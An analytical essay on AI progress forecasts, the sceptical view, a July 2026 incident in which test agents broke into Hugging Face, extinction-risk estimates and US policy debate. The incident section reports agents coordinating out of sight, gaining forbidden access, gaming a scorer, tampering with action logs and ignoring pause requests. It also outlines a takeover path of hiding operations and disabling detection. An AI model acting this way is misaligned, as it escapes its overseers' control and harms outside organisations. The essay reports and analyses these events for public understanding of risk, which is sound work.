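People who expected AI to improve slowly have mostly been wrong. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

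Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

The revenue figure is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will change the economy slowly, because customers don't pay for abilities they never use. But companies can buy a tool faster than they can reorganise around it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried its more advanced "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release. Their claim still fits the national figures on jobs and productivity.

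Todd's results are a reason to distrust anyone who is confident that a particular ability is decades away. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because forecasters who were wrong about test scores and revenue could still be right that people would stop a dangerous system in time.

### Cars and robots

AI's failures in the physical world are still the best evidence for the sceptics. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

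Yet the cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The cars can be safer than people on average and still mishandle a rare situation that most drivers would understand at once.

General-purpose robots are further behind. No existing robot workforce could take over the mines, chip factories and power stations that AI depends on, let alone build new ones. AI therefore still needs human maintainers, which the RAND study stressed as an obstacle to human extinction.

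Present AI systems' limited ability to do physical work protects people, but this protection may not last. Better AI could speed up the design and training of robots, although people would still have to build the first factories and test the machines where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI could also get people to do physical work for it by paying or deceiving them.

### The July 2026 incident

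The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face disproved the sceptical claim that software does no harm unless somebody tells it to.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The best independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

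Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were produced, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

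The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments to get information for the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. But OpenAI also describes agents that got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries, all of them small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

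People were slow to understand what was happening. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents messaging each other and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. The company began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not cover the quality of the company's safeguards. Their conclusions are therefore much stronger on what the agents did than on how well OpenAI protected itself.

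Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic later searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, beginning as early as April.

### Two readings of the incident

Lambert, writing in Interconnects in September 2026, took the milder view that the agents were trying too hard to do what OpenAI had asked. Developers train models to coordinate, keep notes and persist, and these models did so with skills that nobody knew they had. He called it a huge win that "when you squint, the AIs are doing what we told them to do". He was much more critical of the companies, which he thought weren't watching their models closely enough.

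Others think the language of the reports misleads people. BetaKit describes a podcast in which the AI critic Ed Zitron and the computer scientist Cal Newport discuss why words such as "colluding" make software sound human. It is fair to warn people against reading feelings and intentions into software, but the messages, the division of work and the break-in are on record however they are described.

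The milder reading fits the evidence about motive very well. The agents were not plotting against humanity, and nothing suggests that they valued power for its own sake. But this is not very reassuring, because the argument from instrumental convergence assumes neither motive. A reader who replied to Lambert made the related point that any AI in wide use will eventually receive badly specified or malicious instructions, so pursuing its instructions determinedly isn't enough to make it safe.

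Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, sees the incident as an early loss of control. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compared it with cheating documented six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or looked up an answer. Relative to that cheating, she felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

She describes how the rest might happen. Agents establish a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and disable the systems that might detect it. They then recruit newer and more capable models. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents gain control of how it develops AI, and by then governments and armed forces may depend on that AI too. In late August she thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

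Cotra's percentage is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many steps a takeover would require, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but a takeover would require agents to stay hidden for months while people kept paying for the computers. A test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards and impossible tasks is also about the most likely place for such behaviour to appear. Still, Cotra is right that the change from one agent cheating on a test to hundreds working together was large and quick, and that later agents might do more to avoid detection.

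The two readings are compatible, because the agents were pursuing a task that was too hard for them when OpenAI lost control of them. Whether companies can easily prevent a repeat is still disputed.

The incident counts against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They had written that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but these agents did their damage during internal training and testing. They had also thought that control without alignment would not be particularly hard. They could reply that better isolation would have contained the agents without any scientific breakthrough. They may be right, but the company had strong reasons to contain its models and failed to do so for weeks, and a technically simple safeguard doesn't help much if competing companies neglect it.

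### From present systems to superintelligence

The sceptics were wrong to think that AI could not solve new problems, could not choose good experiments and would not attack anyone without being told to. So far they have been right that organisations change slowly, that machines depend on people in the physical world, and that AI's help with research has not set off an intelligence explosion. None of this settles what a superintelligence would do.

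The failed claims were about abilities far short of what it would take to overpower humanity. Proving a theorem doesn't require anyone's cooperation, and nobody is trying to stop the proof. The July agents showed that AI can seek access it shouldn't have, but they were clumsy and misunderstood their situation, and people shut them down. It would be equally rash to infer that a much more capable system would win or that it would make the same mistakes.

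The claims that still stand describe a world in which AI needs people. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately don't look beyond that world. They compare doing so to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. Limiting their view this way is defensible in advice to governments about the next few years, but it means their essay offers no reassurance about what might come afterwards. In a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced the rapid-progress scenario AI 2027, argues against putting off preparations just because a risk isn't immediate.

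The deeper disagreement is about how much extra intelligence would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where computers can far outperform people. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections are partly unpredictable, so a superintelligence might forecast them little better than a good team with simple tools.

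Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that since those tools include AI, better AI makes people more capable too.

That reply is persuasive as long as people control the tools. Someone with a trustworthy AI adviser may well keep up with a rival AI, but people can't rely on the adviser's abilities if it is the system that has stopped cooperating. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections and persuasion, a system might not need to excel at either to be a threat. AI may be able to surpass people by much more at breaking into computers and designing weapons, and being better than people at a few such things could be enough.

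## Estimates of the risk and the public alarm of September 2026

People who agree that AI could in principle overpower humanity still disagree about how likely this is. Many give a p(doom), their personal probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Carlsmith reached his 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, but many people who give a number show no calculation.

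For years, few people outside the field took an interest in these figures, until a senior researcher at Anthropic said publicly in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%.

### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports one of the largest surveys, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. A journal published the results in 2025. The team asked each participant one of three similar questions about extinction. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

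The 1,321 people who answered gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

A few high answers can make the mean three times the median. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% but the mean would be 16.2%, because the two highest answers make up about three quarters of the total. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but someone who considers each researcher equally likely to be right and needs a single probability should use the mean.

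The answers also depend on the wording. In a similar survey in 2022, the typical respondent gave 5% for AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified humans losing control of AI as the cause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The second figure can't be higher if the answers are consistent, because losing control is only one way in which AI advances could cause such an outcome. Chance differences between the people who got each version may explain part of the gap, but naming a cause probably also makes a disaster easier to imagine.

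Who answers matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event began. People who attend a discussion of existential risk are often worried about it already. The Harvard question also differed slightly in wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and was asked more than two years later. Grace's survey has a milder self-selection problem, because researchers with strong views in either direction have more reason to reply.

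Skill at building AI does not make someone an authority on what it will do to the world. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Some might become more worried if they knew the arguments, while others might find them weak.

### Superforecasters against experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on particular dangers estimated the risk of various catastrophes this century. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The two groups then spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for being persuasive, but their estimates barely converged. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises in 2023 also gave a much lower overall estimate than he did.

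The groups probably disagreed because they started from different assumptions, such as how often predictions of an unprecedented disaster come true. If the only cause had been that one group lacked information, months of discussion should have brought them closer together.

Superforecasters have the better record, but their record says little about very rare events. Forecasting tournaments commonly square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. Compared with a perfect forecast, this tenfold error costs on average

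(0.01 − 0.001)<sup>2</sup> = 0.000081

points per question. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% costs 0.01 points, over a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score and still be wrong by a factor of ten about extinction. The experts have a different weakness, since many of them chose their field because they were already worried.

### What language models answered

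In November 2026 Kauk put the main question from Grace's survey to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available setting. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, and 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

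More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but not higher. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, although it raised the upper end of its plausible range.

It would be a mistake to count this as 241 new opinions. The models learned from much of the same writing, which may have included Grace's question and its published results, and developers also train them in how to talk about such subjects. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A formula from statistics shows how quickly agreement loses its value when sources share their errors. If *n* estimates have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, they are worth about as much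 as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. Nobody has measured the correlation for these models, but adding more of them would not help much if it is high.

The link with price is harder to interpret. Perhaps more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or perhaps they have picked up more of what worried researchers have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers keep published figures out of the training data. Until someone does, the main lesson is that a person who asks a chatbot about extinction may come away believing in a consensus that human experts don't share.

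### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

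The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure they faced, but did not call it fake. Staff at Anthropic understood the danger but carried on because they expected a less careful rival to get there first. He also thought that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone, and that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

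Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes the researcher as calling the risk from present models low. He was worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. This is consistent with his 10% estimate, which is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. Good behaviour by today's models therefore does little to refute the estimate. Evidence that AI research was speeding up only slowly would count against it much more.

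Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that week, made a more conditional claim. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die" (quoted in Axios). He did not say how likely people were to build it that way, so someone who thinks the chance is only 1% could agree with his statement.

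Similar warnings had come in July, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. But Nolan notes that this time senior staff still at Anthropic publicly backed a colleague who had resigned. The summer's break-ins had also made the danger easier to picture. In the same week, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

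### The response in Washington

On 14 September, shares in AI companies fell around the world after the heads of some of the largest called for slower development. President Trump wrote the same day that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

Some members of Congress from both parties disagreed with him. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill requiring companies to include a "kill switch" that a person could operate. But the Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before the November elections.

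The senators leading on AI discussed a "duty of care", which would require AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, says the commerce secretary would also be able to send government auditors to test the companies' models. Negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" meant. They were also considering a ban on states enforcing some of their own AI laws.

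That last idea divided people who wanted regulation. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory standards and independent audits, but did not want Congress to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, said the parties had not agreed, so the committee would have to wait until after the elections. In October six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. The November elections favoured candidates who supported AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

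### Whether extinction has a base rate

The risk of extinction from AI can't be estimated by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, or by calculating the outcome, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that this leaves only personal judgement, which they considered too unreliable to guide policy. A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters earn it on other kinds of questions.

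Laplace's rule of succession, a formula people sometimes use for events that have never happened, shows how serious the difficulty is. If an event has not happened in *n* periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1 / (*n* + 2) in the next one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a naive use of the rule puts the chance of human extinction in the next century at no more than about 1%.

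The answer depends on what one counts:

| Periods survived so far | Chance in the next period |
|---|---|
| About 3,000 centuries since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 0.03% per century |
| About 100 centuries since farming began | 1% per century |
| About 8 decades since the first electronic computers | 10% per decade |

The last row matches Hubinger's figure, but this is no evidence for the figure, because the rule doesn't determine which row to use. The long record of human survival mostly concerns natural dangers, so it is weak evidence about a new technology. Critics are therefore right that the estimates lack a base rate, but this is equally a problem for any confident claim that the risk is close to zero.

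### Different outcomes behind similar numbers

People often quote these figures side by side although they refer to different events.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date |
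| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date |

The dates attached to these estimates matter a great deal. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean about 1.4% in the next decade. Hubinger's figure is seven times that. The comparison is rough because he fears a particular event, the arrival of superintelligence, rather than a constant yearly risk.

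The outcomes differ as well. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is one answer, and it makes sense to include it in a measure of existential risk. But people can't tell from a figure that combines it with extinction how likely they are to be killed, which most of those who read about the risk in September wanted to know.

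Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks it is useless to estimate the chance of annihilation. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on infrastructure seriously. He worries that the alarm will leave little room for people who hold both views. But his claim that extinction is extremely unlikely is an estimate too, and it has no better base rate than Hubinger's.

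Benthall also asks what the danger actually is. He breaks risk down as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For an engineered virus, the hazard is that someone makes it, the exposure is the lives at stake, and the vulnerability is how easily it could reach and kill people. AI researchers may know something about how much AI would help someone make a virus, but they have no special knowledge of how the virus would spread. Benthall thinks people who fear such viruses should be just as worried about weak public health institutions. This is good advice on misuse, but it is less helpful for a hostile superintelligence, which could make a weapon and weaken people's defences at the same time.

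In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks the fear is about one narrow kind of system, agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run for days without supervision. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue. His description fits the July incident well, but Hubinger had said that present models were not his main concern.

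Newport took up that concern in a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that it would need many more technical breakthroughs. He is right that no one has shown a complete route. But people who expected slow progress in AI have a poor record, so it is hard to be confident that the missing breakthroughs are far away.

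### The people who give the numbers

Lambert thinks that working at a leading AI company distorts people's judgement. He describes an almost religious energy at these companies, above all at Anthropic. Many of their researchers bet on AI early and were repeatedly right, which he thinks has made them too sure of what comes next. People who believe they are building the most important technology in history may well overestimate its power. But they have also seen unreleased models and know how much of their own research AI already does, so their estimates deserve attention. Outsiders can't check much of what those estimates are based on.

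The suspicion that these warnings were marketing for Anthropic's share sale fits Coxon badly. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owns a stake in OpenAI, but the temporary ban he suggested is unlikely to raise its value. Hubinger's case is less clear because he stayed at Anthropic, but telling investors that the company has no plan to control its future product is unlikely to attract them.

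### How to use an uncertain estimate

Estimating a risk with numbers, rather than calling it "serious" or "overblown", makes it easier for two people to find out where they disagree. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within a decade, and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 10% risk. Another person accepts the 20% but puts the chance of superintelligence at only 1%, which gives 0.2%. They disagree about AI progress, not about how dangerous a superintelligence would be, so measuring how fast AI research is speeding up could bring their estimates closer together.

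Axios notes that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that doesn't make it safe to ignore. A sceptic who is 90% sure that there is no risk, but sees a 10% chance that the worried side is right to put it at 30%, has an overall probability of catastrophe of 3%. To get it below 0.1%, the sceptic would have to be more than 99.6% sure that the worried side is wrong, and few arguments about an unprecedented technology justify such certainty.

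Even a small probability of human extinction can matter. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* argues that even a 5% chance could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far lower, but multiplied by eight billion people it still gives about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

That calculation can justify almost anything if people apply it carelessly, because someone can invent a tiny chance of disaster for any technology. It is more useful for identifying precautions that don't depend on the exact figure. Independent testing and better security at AI companies would be worth their cost whether the risk is 0.38% or 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which could mean giving up large benefits. Its value depends much more on the size of the risk and on whether other countries would join,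 and opinion surveys can't settle either question.
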